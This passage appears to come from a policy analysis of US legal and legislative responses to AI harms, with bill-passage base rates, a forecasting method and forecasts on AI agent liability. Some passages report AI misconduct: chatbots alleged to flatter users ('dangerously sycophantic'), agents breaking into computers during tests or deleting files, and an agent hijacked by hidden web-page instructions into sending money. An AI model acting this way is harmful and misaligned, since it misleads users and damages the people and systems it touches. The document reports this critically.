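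The Senate has passed the bill unanimously twice. The second time, in January 2026, followed an outcry over AI-generated images of women, Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. The bill targets the people who make and spread deepfakes, and OpenAI supports it. Senator Cynthia Lummis objected to an earlier version in 2024 because platforms might face many lawsuits, but there is little sign of organized opposition now.

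House leaders have not allowed a vote. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) reports that four anonymous people working on the bill told Politico that Republican leaders did not want to give its lead House sponsor, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a victory before a possible presidential campaign. Jim Jordan, who chairs the relevant committee, said only that talks were continuing with Laurel Lee, the bill's lead Republican, but Lee expressed "growing concern" about the delay. The activist Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol on November 17 to ask for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). The bill had still not received one on December 2. Like KOSA, it expires on January 3 if the House does not act.

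States have begun to regulate the tools, which is legally riskier than punishing people who publish the images. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, and Elon Musk's xAI sued in July 2026 to block the ban on First Amendment grounds. Masnick, a Techdirt writer and longtime critic of internet regulation, condemns the apps but thinks the law is so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional.

### Chatbots and minors

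In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed in May 2025, including product liability claims about the app's design. The judge declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

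Existing law therefore covered this harm within seven months of the first prominent suit, much faster than it reached social media design. This is probably because a chatbot's replies come from the company's own software, not from another user, which makes Section 230 a weaker defense. In Garcia's case, Character.AI relied on the First Amendment instead of Section 230, so TNW's (2026) report that courts have rejected Section 230 defenses for chatbots is too strong as a description of that case. Until appeals courts rule, it is safer to treat Section 230 as a weak defense than to assume it is unavailable.

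Plaintiffs soon used the same theory against OpenAI. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued the company in August 2025 over his suicide. Seven more suits followed on a single day in November, on behalf of teenagers and adults, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The plaintiffs in those suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic," meaning far too eager to agree with users. Their claims include wrongful death and assisted suicide.

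Federal regulators have done less. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children who use them. The agency was using its power to study an industry, so the inquiry counts as reinterpreting existing law only if an enforcement action follows.

In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general went further and warned technology companies that they would use "every facet" of their authority to protect children from predatory AI products, according to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2025). Law360's *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* quotes Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, who helps lead a bipartisan task force on AI, on the reason for acting: "Congress hasn't put basic protections in place, and we can't wait."

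Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on October 14, each in its own courts. They allege that OpenAI broke state consumer protection laws by designing ChatGPT to flatter users and simulate compassion, and by misleading consumers about its safety. They want civil penalties, damages and changes to the product. Some also ask for limits on developing self-improving AI models unless the developer can show that the models share human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That is a lot to ask for in a consumer protection case, so if such a demand ever succeeds, it will probably be in a settlement, as with the limits Meta accepted on teenage use.

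The campaign against OpenAI is still much smaller than the one against Meta. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report from the newsletter Platformer, contrasts the eight states with the 42 attorneys general who took part in the Meta litigation in 2023, and adds that seven of the eight states' attorneys general are Republicans. The earlier warning letter had far more signatures, but signing a letter takes very little effort. OpenAI says that its protections for young users are better than those of many competitors and that any new policy should cover the whole industry. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) presents the suits as an extension of the states' scrutiny of social media.

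State legislatures were acting at the same time. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025. Operators must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human, maintain a procedure for responding to suicidal messages, and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An injured user can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater. Governor Gavin Newsom signed this bill and vetoed a stricter one that would have kept children from using many companion chatbots. This fits the claim that organized opposition leads to weaker statutes.

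New York had already passed a shorter law on AI companions, and Washington and Oregon followed California in 2026. By April, 25 states were considering chatbot laws, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen reported in *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws* (Hanson, 2026).

Congress has considered many bills but enacted none. The SAFE BOTs Act, which passed the House in June 2026 as part of the KIDS Act, would require a chatbot to tell minors that it is software and not a licensed professional. The GUARD Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would also require age verification, and in August Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as introduced.

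Another Senate bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, would require risk assessments before a company offers a chatbot to children, require annual independent audits, and ban chatbots that mimic emotion to isolate a child, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee approved four bills on children's online safety in August, some covering chatbots, and that several senators dismissed the House package as "toothless."

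The predictors correctly indicated that courts would apply existing law and that a federal statute would come slowly. They gave no reason to expect so many states to pass statutes on a harm that existing law already covered.

### Biased hiring tools

Federal law has banned discrimination in hiring since the 1960s, whether a manager or a computer rejects the applicant. In 2022, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued iTutorGroup over software that automatically rejected older applicants. That case needed no new reading of the law, because the software allegedly applied an explicit age limit. Responsibility is harder to assign when a vendor's model learns to disfavor a group and thousands of employers use it.

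Derek Mobley raised that question in 2023, when he sued Workday rather than the employers that used its hiring platform. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform without success. The statutes cover employers, employment agencies and their agents. In July 2024, a federal judge in California held that Workday was not plausibly an employment agency but could be an agent, because employers had allegedly handed their traditional job of rejecting candidates to its software. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley's right to proceed.

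In May 2025, the judge let the age claims go forward as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over can join. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications during the period at issue. At that scale, a claim against one vendor can matter more than many claims against separate employers.

However, the age claims rely on disparate impact, and two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination statute lets existing employees, but not job applicants, bring such claims. Those decisions do not bind a judge in California, but they give Workday a serious argument on appeal.

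By then, the federal government had changed sides. The EEOC took down its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025. In April, President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact enforcement, and the EEOC later moved to close the complaints that relied on the theory. Mobley's case continued because a private plaintiff had brought it. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute that covers race and sex discrimination in employment, so the EEOC cannot delete it the way the CFPB deleted the effects test in lending.

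The predictors do well here. They would have led a forecaster to expect a court to extend existing law, the agency to reverse its position along partisan lines, and Congress to pass no statute. An Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would protect people from algorithmic discrimination and let them sue, but Steptoe's tracker lists it only as introduced.

The main exception is Colorado, which passed the first broad state law on AI discrimination in May 2024. The law required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, including hiring. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025, after business groups objected to its cost, the legislature delayed the law until the end of June 2026.

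The legislature then replaced the law in May 2026, before any of the original duties took effect. The new version, which takes effect in 2027, mainly requires notices, explanations of unfavorable decisions and a chance for human review. Jacobson and colleagues' findings suggested this outcome, because a notice requirement usually attracts more support than a duty to prevent bias. The new requirements are close to those lenders have faced since the 1970s.

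Illinois took a simpler approach. In 2024, it amended its Human Rights Act to bar employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and the amendment took effect in January 2026. Both states legislated even though federal and state discrimination laws already covered hiring.

### Copying works for training

Companies train AI models on enormous collections of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. The Copyright Act of 1976 gives owners the exclusive right to copy their works, and Section 230 doesn't block their claims over training. Nobody disputes that training involves copying, so the argument is over fair use, an exception that Congress wrote as four broad factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

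Copyright owners also had strong reasons to sue, because a court can award up to $150,000 for each willfully infringed work. A suit over thousands of books could threaten even a large company. The predictors therefore suggested that courts would handle the issue, and Congress seemed unlikely to choose between two well-organized industries.

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other on whether training AI models on copyrighted books was fair use. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's use of books to train its Claude models was fair use, comparing it to reading to learn to write. But he held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. In a case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for the company because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He warned that training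 without permission would often be illegal, since a model could flood the market with competing books.

Anthropic faced a trial over the pirated copies and agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. The settlement got final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). It compensates for books acquired illegally, but it didn't establish that an AI company must pay to train on books it has bought.

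The same article describes the first major appeals court decision. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. The court held that this was not fair use but distinguished the tool from generative AI, so it did not settle whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use. If one appeals court did answer that question, the others would not have to follow it unless the Supreme Court ruled the same way.

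Congress has not changed the law. The TRAIN Act would give copyright owners a way to find out whether a developer had used their works, but in August Steptoe still listed it as introduced. States can do little about the copying itself because federal law preempts most state claims equivalent to copyright claims. California has required developers to publish summaries of their training data, which helps owners discover that their works were used but gives them no right to payment.

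The predictors correctly pointed to existing law as the route, but they don't predict which side will win. A fair use ruling still applies existing law to the harm, even though the copyright owner gets nothing. If appeals courts side with the AI companies, authors and publishers will have a stronger reason to ask Congress for a statute, and the technology industry will have an equally strong reason to block it.

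### Hits and misses

The predictors concern the courts and Congress. The table also tests their most natural extension to the states, that a state legislature has less reason to act on a harm that existing law covers.

| Harm | Prediction | Outcome by early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Congress makes platforms remove the images | TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025 | Hit |
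| Sexual deepfakes | Congress gives victims a clear right to sue | DEFIANCE Act waiting in the House | Miss |
| Chatbots and minors | Courts apply existing law and Congress passes nothing | Claims proceed from May 2025; no federal statute | Hit |
| Chatbots and minors | States leave the harm to existing law | California and several other states legislate | Miss |
| Biased hiring tools | Courts apply existing law and Congress passes nothing | Claims proceed from July 2024; no federal statute | Hit |
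| Biased hiring tools | States leave the harm to existing law | Colorado and Illinois legislate | Miss |
| Copying for training | Courts apply existing law and Congress passes nothing | Mixed fair use rulings; no federal statute | Hit |

The score was four hits and three misses, but three of the hits were easy. A forecaster who ignored all eight features and always predicted that courts would use existing law and Congress would do nothing would also have been right about chatbots, hiring and copying. In August, Steptoe's tracker, which covers a selection of bills, described dozens of active federal proposals and listed only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The features improved on the simple forecast only by identifying the harm on which Congress did act, and a single success could be luck.

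The DEFIANCE Act shows a flaw in how the table measures opposition. The table covers whether an industry or campaign group will fight a bill, which is a fair guide to how members would vote, but leaves out whether the people who control the House schedule want a vote. Even a bill that passed the Senate unanimously needs their cooperation, and they may withhold it for reasons unrelated to the harm. The first lady championed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and it had Republican sponsors in both chambers, so leaders gained from passing it. A forecaster should therefore check who would get credit for a bill as well as who would be burdened by it.

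The two state misses have a different cause. The same publicity often leads to both a lawsuit and a state bill. A legislator who reads about a teenager's death can introduce a bill while the family's case is still in its early stages, and most states have no equivalent of the Senate's 60-vote hurdle. A statute can also require warnings and safeguards before anyone is hurt. An existing legal basis therefore helps a forecaster predict the first response, but it helps much less in predicting whether some state will also pass a law.

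A forecast that Colorado would pass an AI discrimination statute by the end of 2024 would have been correct, but a company that planned around the statute's original duties would still have been wrong. Social media laws are already a reason to estimate separately the probability that a state law will be enforced, and that estimate should also account for the chance that legislators rewrite the law first.

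## From historical patterns to probabilities

The eight predictors show whether to raise or lower a forecast, but not where to start or how much to adjust. The starting point is a base rate, which ranges from about 2 percent to about 40 percent for recent Congresses, depending on what a forecaster counts. The choice of what to count can therefore matter more than any predictor.

### How often federal bills become law

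Members of Congress introduce thousands of measures and enact very few. The totals below come from *US Congress Legislature*, a page on the bill-tracking service LegiScan.

| Congress | Introduced | Completed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–2018) | 13,557 | 338 | 2.5% |
| 116th (2019–2020) | 16,601 | 344 | 2.1% |
| 117th (2021–2022) | 17,823 | 365 | 2.0% |
| 118th (2023–2024) | 19,315 | 275 | 1.4% |
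| 119th (to mid-June 2026) | 16,767 | 101 | 0.6% |

The introduced totals appear to include resolutions, most of which could never become law, so the enactment rate for bills alone is somewhat higher. The 119th Congress also had more than six months left in mid-June, including the weeks after the election, when Congress often passes its largest bills. Even so, the trend is downward. Members introduced 42 percent more measures in the 118th Congress than in the 115th, but the 118th produced the fewest laws since at least the 1980s, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024).

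AI bills become law about as often as other bills. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, searched 82,967 federal bills from 2015 onward and found 558 with titles about AI, of which 14 (2.5 percent) had become law. A title search misses AI provisions inside larger laws. As of August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act was still the only enacted law on Steptoe's list for this Congress.

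The odds improve greatly once a bill passes one chamber. *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman 2024) followed the more than 700 House bills that reached the Senate in each Congress from the 115th to the 117th. In each Congress, 28 percent became law on their own and another 7 to 12 percent became law as part of other bills, for a total of 35 to 40 percent. Most of the others died in a Senate committee without a hearing. Senate bills did better in the House. Of those that passed the Senate as separate bills, 46 to 64 percent became law, depending on the Congress.

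These rates probably overstate a contested bill's chances, because many bills that pass a chamber do things nobody opposes, such as naming a post office.

### Why a rate per bill is too low for a harm

Someone forecasting the response to a harm doesn't need to know which bill will pass. At least five bills in the current Congress would regulate chatbots that children use: the SAFE BOTs, GUARD, SAFE KIDS, CHAT and People-First Chatbot Acts. If Congress passed only one of these five, the success rate per bill would be 20 percent, even though Congress had legislated on the harm.

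Rival bills tend to fail together, for instance because of the same dispute over preemption, so treating their chances as independent overstates the chance that at least one passes. For twenty bills with a 2.5 percent chance each, assuming independence gives a 40 percent chance.

Text also moves from one bill to another. In August, Steptoe still listed the SAFE BOTs Act as introduced, although the House had already passed its text inside the KIDS Act. Volden and Wiseman compared the wording of bills and laws to find such cases. Among Senate bills that got past the committee stage, the number that became law inside a larger bill rose from 36 in the 115th Congress to 102 in the 117th. A count based on bill numbers would record all 102 as failures. Congress often adds other legislation to the annual defense bill because it passes one nearly every year. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators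 still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that senators still hoped in mid-November to use it for online safety.

Many bills are not serious attempts to make law. In New York's 2023–24 session, legislators introduced 13,375 bills and the governor signed 11 percent, according to Reinvent Albany's *One in Nine Bills Introduced by NYS Legislature Becomes Law* (2025). About half had a sponsor in only one house, so they could not pass. Excluding these bills doubles the rate to about 22 percent.

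A better unit is one harm in one Congress. Six AI harms have had both bills in Congress and wide public attention: sexual deepfakes, chatbots and minors, biased hiring tools, copying for training, AI robocalls and election deepfakes. Over the 118th and 119th Congresses, that makes 12 chances for a statute. Excluding chatbots in the 118th, which was nearly over when the first prominent lawsuit appeared, leaves 11. Congress passed a statute in one of the 11, a rate of 9 percent per harm per Congress. With so few cases, the true rate could be under 1 percent or as high as 40 percent.

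### State AI bills

States pass a much larger share of their AI bills than Congress does. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) provides an early baseline for the states. The National Conference of State Legislatures database it used listed 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 (15 percent) became law.

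Parinandi and colleagues then looked for features of states that were associated with adopting AI laws. States were less likely to adopt them when unemployment or inflation was high, perhaps because legislators did not want to appear to promote a technology that destroys jobs. This finding is shaky because the statistical model used 15 variables to explain at most 27 laws, and its inflation figure was national, with only one value per year. States where Democrats controlled the whole government were more likely to adopt AI laws, but that link was weak.

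The clearest partisan difference was in how individual legislators voted. On bills to protect consumers from AI, Republicans were 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote yes. But Republicans still had an estimated 84 percent chance of voting yes, because bills that reach a final vote usually pass. Partisanship probably stops more bills before the final vote than during it.

In August 2025, Parinandi called the study "already dated" in the Niskanen Center podcast episode *Making AI policy* (2025). The study's data ended a few months before ChatGPT's release. The number of state AI laws grew from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024, according to *Regulating AI* by Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026).

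In more recent figures, the passage rate varies widely with what a bill does. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, a study for the Brookings Institution, sorted 386 state bills from 2025 into three themes. By October 20, states had passed 44 of the 114 bills on responsible governance, or 38.6 percent. Many of these concerned how government is run, which seldom divides the parties. States had passed 15.5 percent of the bills on transparency and trust, and a smaller share of those protecting individuals. These shares may rise, since 80 percent of the transparency bills were still active.

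Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, found a similar rate for the narrower topic of labeling AI-generated content. They used keyword searches to collect 43 bills and laws, mostly American, from 2022 to the start of 2025. Seven of them, or 16 percent, had become law.

The percentage of bills that pass can be a misleading guide to whether any state will legislate, as chatbots show. In 2026, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). At least four states have passed chatbot laws since 2025. The success rate per bill is low, but a forecast that some state would legislate was correct.

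Counts by topic can also be wrong. In an earlier article, the Brookings team reported that none of the 2025 bills on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material had become law yet. But by Ballotpedia's count, 13 more states had sexual deepfake laws in July 2025 than in January. The team may have checked too early, or its tracker may have missed some laws. A forecaster should therefore compare any count of bills with a list of the laws in force.

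Denford and colleagues also looked for combinations of six state traits, such as income, education and the governor's party, that were associated with bills passing or stalling. Bills tended to stall in states with weak business environments or less educated workforces. They also tended to stall where a Democratic governor faced a Republican legislature, possibly because legislators wanted to deny the governor a victory. House leaders reportedly had a similar motive for holding up the DEFIANCE Act. Because the analysis covers a single year and does not test the patterns on new bills, they are better used as hypotheses than as probabilities in a forecast. The team plans to repeat the analysis with the 2026 sessions.

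### Predicting passage with language models

Le and colleagues tested whether language models could predict which AI bills would pass. Their project, PolicyCast, included 99 bills with known outcomes, of which 38 were adopted and 61 failed. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of adopted bills and the share of failed bills that a method predicts correctly. Random guessing scores 0.50.

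| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only whether the bill is US federal | 0.86 |
| Text of the bill | 0.80 |
| Text and earlier events | 0.89 |
| Discussion among several AI agents | 0.96 |

A rule that uses one fact therefore outscored a language model that had a summary of the bill and information on how rarely federal AI bills pass. The rule works because the sample mixes federal bills, which mostly failed, with bills from places that adopt far more of their bills. It cannot distinguish one federal bill from another, so on a set of only federal bills it would predict failure every time and score 0.50.

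Adding dated events that came before the decision raised the score from 0.80 to 0.89. The whole gain came from the 36 percent of bills that had any such events on record. This supports looking at a bill's history as well as its wording, but some of the gain may come from hindsight. Many of the events came from analyses written after the bill's date, and a writer who knows the outcome may choose events that point toward it.

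Contamination is a more serious problem with the 0.96 result. Of the bills, 64 percent had been decided before developers trained the models, so the models may have reproduced outcomes from their training data instead of predicting them. Le and colleagues checked for this by asking models six direct questions about events from 2023 onward. GPT-3.5 answered four correctly, although its training data supposedly ended in 2021, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all six correctly. The records of which models and bills were used are also incomplete. Discussion among agents did not consistently improve results on the project's other tasks, which makes memorization a more likely explanation for the high score.

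### From a base rate to a forecast

The method starts with a question whose answer anyone could verify. For chatbots and minors, it could be "By December 31, 2028, will the United States enact a federal law that names or defines AI chatbots and requires their operators to protect minors in some specific way?" A provision inside a larger law counts, but one that only orders a study does not. The bill must become law by the deadline, with or without the president's signature, but the duties can take effect later.

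The forecaster next chooses a reference class, the group of past cases that supplies the base rate. The rate of 9 percent per harm per Congress fits this question best. The forecast period is slightly longer than one Congress, so 10 percent is a reasonable starting estimate.

Adjustments are easier with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. The forecaster multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each predictor. This ratio is how common the predictor is among harms that got a statute, divided by how common it is among harms that did not. If the industry wanted a national rule in 60 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second, the ratio would be 2. A ratio below 1 lowers the forecast. A predictor present in nearly every case in the reference class should have a ratio close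 to 1, because the base rate already reflects it.

Multiplying the ratios is strictly correct only if the features are independent within each group, and they rarely are. For example, public sympathy for young victims helped the KIDS Act pass the House, so counting both the sympathy and the vote at full strength would count some of the same evidence twice. A simple correction is to take the square root of an overlapping feature's ratio, which moves the ratio closer to 1.

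The history of AI harms is too short to measure these ratios, so the ones below are judgments.

| Feature | Full ratio | Corrected ratio | Reason for correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The House has passed a chatbot bill | 5 | 5 | None |
| Young victims, with proposals ready | 1.5 | 1.2 | Helped win the House vote |
| Industry wants one national rule | 2 | 1.4 | Helped win the House vote |
| Organized opposition | 0.5 | 0.7 | The House voted yes despite it |
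| Courts already apply existing law | 0.7 | 0.7 | None |
| **All five multiplied** | **5.25** | **4.1** | |

The House vote matters most. For an ordinary bill, passing the House raises the chance of becoming law from around 2.5 percent to around 36 percent, which multiplies the odds by about 22. The multiplier for this bill is much smaller because the vote lapses on January 3, 2027, and the next House will have to start again.

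Ambrose, who works at a technology policy think tank, already warns of a patchwork of state chatbot laws, the usual argument for a national rule. Opposition also comes from outside industry. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) objects to another federal chatbot bill on behalf of the digital rights group EFF.

Multiplying 0.11 by 4.1 gives odds of about 0.46. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability of 31 percent. The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

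| Changed assumption | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Base rate of 5% | 18% |
| Base rate of 20% | 51% |
| Ratio of 2 for the House vote | 15% |
| Ratio of 10 for the House vote | 48% |
| No correction for overlap | 37% |
| Only a duty of care counts | 8% |

The last row lowers the ratio for opposition to 0.35, because companies fight a duty of care hardest. It also lowers the ratio for the House vote to 2, because the House bill has no such duty. By changing the question, this row changes the answer more than any other row does. Two people who say they disagree about whether Congress will "act on chatbots" may simply have different statutes in mind.

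A forecaster can check the result by following a bill through its stages. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Congress passes chatbot provisions before January 3, perhaps in the defense bill. If it doesn't, there is a 60 percent chance that the next House passes a new bill, which then has a 40 percent chance of becoming law. The 40 percent is the top of Volden and Wiseman's range. The total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.40, or about 32 percent. This is close to the earlier result but supports it only mildly, since the forecaster picks both sets of numbers and may nudge them toward each other. The calculation also leaves out bills that start in the Senate, which would add to the total, so one in three is a reasonable forecast.

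In this version, if Congress adjourns without passing a law, the first 10 percent disappears and the forecast should fall to about a quarter. House bills became law on their own at the same rate under unified and divided government, so which party controls each chamber matters less at that stage than one might expect.

### Scoring forecasts

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 33 percent for the chatbot question would score 0.45 if Congress passes a statute and 0.11 if it doesn't.

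Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is 33 percent, reporting 33 percent gives an expected score of 0.22, compared with 0.25 for reporting 50 percent and 0.33 for reporting zero. A single result is weak evidence of skill, so a forecaster needs the average over many questions.

The score penalizes overconfidence. After the Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate by a wide margin in 2024, someone might have given it an 80 percent chance of becoming law in that Congress. It didn't become law, so that forecast would have scored 0.64. Someone who knew that only about half of the bills that pass the Senate become law, and said 50 percent, would have scored 0.25.

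Forecasting platforms are a source of outside probability estimates. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts, while Kalshi and Polymarket let people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 33 cents suggests a chance of about 33 percent. The price may understate the chance of a distant event because buyers have to tie up their money. If they could earn 5 percent a year elsewhere, a contract with a 33 percent chance of paying out in two years would be worth only about 30 cents to them, unless the platform paid interest.

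A platform's average score on AI laws can make it look more skilled than it is, because most federal AI bills fail. Someone who gave each of the 558 AI bills a 2.5 percent chance would have scored 0.024, close to perfect, without knowing anything about them. It is more useful to compare the platform's score with what the base rate would have scored on the same questions. A good record on elections or economic figures is only indirect evidence of skill at predicting statutes.

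The wording of a platform's question can also make its probability hard to compare. A question about whether the KIDS Act will become law could resolve "no" even if Congress passed all of the act's chatbot provisions as part of the defense bill.

AI forecasters also need to be compared with a base rate, and tested on questions that are still open when they answer, so that the outcomes cannot be in their training data. PolicyCast falls short of the second requirement. Its three main models also date from 2024 or earlier, so its scores are poor evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do. A forecaster who consults a current model should give it the bill's dated history as well as its text, and ask for its probability before showing it anyone else's.

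## Forecast for harms caused by AI agents

An AI agent can buy the wrong thing, use a website whose owner has barred it, delete a company's files or break into someone else's computers. Existing law covers parts of all four problems, so through 2028 courts and attorneys general will probably handle most cases, and Congress will probably pass no law aimed at any of the four.

Every question in the table has a deadline of December 31, 2028. A claim "goes forward" if a judge refuses to dismiss at least part of it before trial.

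| Harm | Question | Author's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted purchases | Will a US court rule on whether an AI agent's purchase or payment binds its user? | 60% |
| | Will Congress pass a law on who bears the cost? | 3% |
| Unwelcome access | Will a US court let a contract or trespass claim against an agent's maker go forward? | 75% |
| | Will Congress pass a law on when agents may use a website? | 4% |
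| Injury or loss | Will a US court let a negligence or product liability claim over an agent's actions go forward? | 85% |
| | Will Congress make AI developers liable for harm their systems cause? | 5% |
| Break-ins during tests | Will a California court let the state's public nuisance claim against OpenAI go forward? | 55% |
| | Will American prosecutors charge an AI developer with a crime over such a break-in? | 3% |
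| | Will Congress require developers to contain the agents they test? | 10% |
| | Will the European Commission fine a developer over such a break-in? | 20% |

The estimates for Congress start from the base rate of about 10 percent for a widely noticed AI harm, adjusted by the odds method.

### Unwanted contracts and purchases

If someone tells an agent to reorder three bags of coffee and it orders 30, the main law on whether the buyer must pay is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. It allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts that electronic agents help to form, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound."

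The drafters of the 1999 act described such a program as a tool and wrote that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They foresaw that AI might let programs learn and act autonomously, and they expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly. Harms caused by AI agents therefore have a clearer basis in existing law than most new harms do.

The act fits less well when the agent makes a mistake. A person who mistypes an order on a store's automated website can cancel it if the site gave no chance to correct the error and the person acts promptly. But that rule covers a person's error when dealing with the other side's program, and here the coffee buyer's own program made the error. The buyer would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which rarely helps unless the seller knew or should have known that something was wrong.

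Singapore's highest court faced a similar problem in 2020. After a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, a trading program run by the firm B2C2 sold currency at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. A program cannot know that anyone has made a mistake, so the court considered what its programmer had known and ruled for B2C2. That approach is harder to apply to an AI agent, whose developer may have had no particular transaction in mind.

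Legislators who want a rule could copy an optional provision from the model law on automated contracts that the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted in 2024. It stops a party from relying on an automated system's action if that party knew, or should have known, that the system's user did not expect the action. This would help someone whose agent agreed to pay $3,000 for a $30 kettle. It probably would not help the coffee buyer, because plenty of people order 30 bags and the seller would have little reason to think the order was unexpected.

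Payment law fits AI agents less well. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, a consumer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of learning it was stolen generally loses no more than $50. This cap applies only to an "unauthorized" transfer, meaning one that a person other than the consumer started without authority and that did not benefit the consumer. An AI agent is not a person, and the consumer usually gave it the card details. A bank could therefore argue that the consumer made the payment, using the agent as a tool.

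The consumer has a better argument if a criminal hijacks the agent, for instance by hiding instructions on a web page that make it send money. In that case, a person without authority has arguably started the transfer. The official commentary on the 1978 act's regulation covers a thief who obtains a card or password through fraud, and a court could extend that reasoning to a thief who tricks the software.

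Dickinson cites the legal scholar Richard Epstein's view that contract law can keep up with the fastest innovations if legislators keep it simple. That seems right for most purchases by agents. Few disputes will reach a judge, because the sums are small, merchants often give refunds, and many customers have agreed to arbitration, so the estimate for a court ruling is only 60 percent. Both estimates would rise most if a hijacking emptied thousands of accounts and banks then refused refunds.

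### Access against a website owner's wishes

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking, and victims can sue under it. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, they must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or went beyond the access it had, and obtained information. They must also prove that they lost at least $5,000 within a year.

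Amazon sued Perplexity under the act in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant's traffic, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, found "strong evidence" of a violation and ordered Perplexity in March 2026 to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Chesney relied on a Ninth Circuit decision against Power Ventures, which had kept using Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

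On August 4, the Ninth Circuit vacated Chesney's order. No federal appeals court had previously considered how the hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The decision depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back navigation instructions. The user's own browser, not Perplexity's servers, then contacts Amazon.

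The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and concluded that the user is the one accessing Amazon. They also applied the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, because Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason. On September 10, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Perplexity out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

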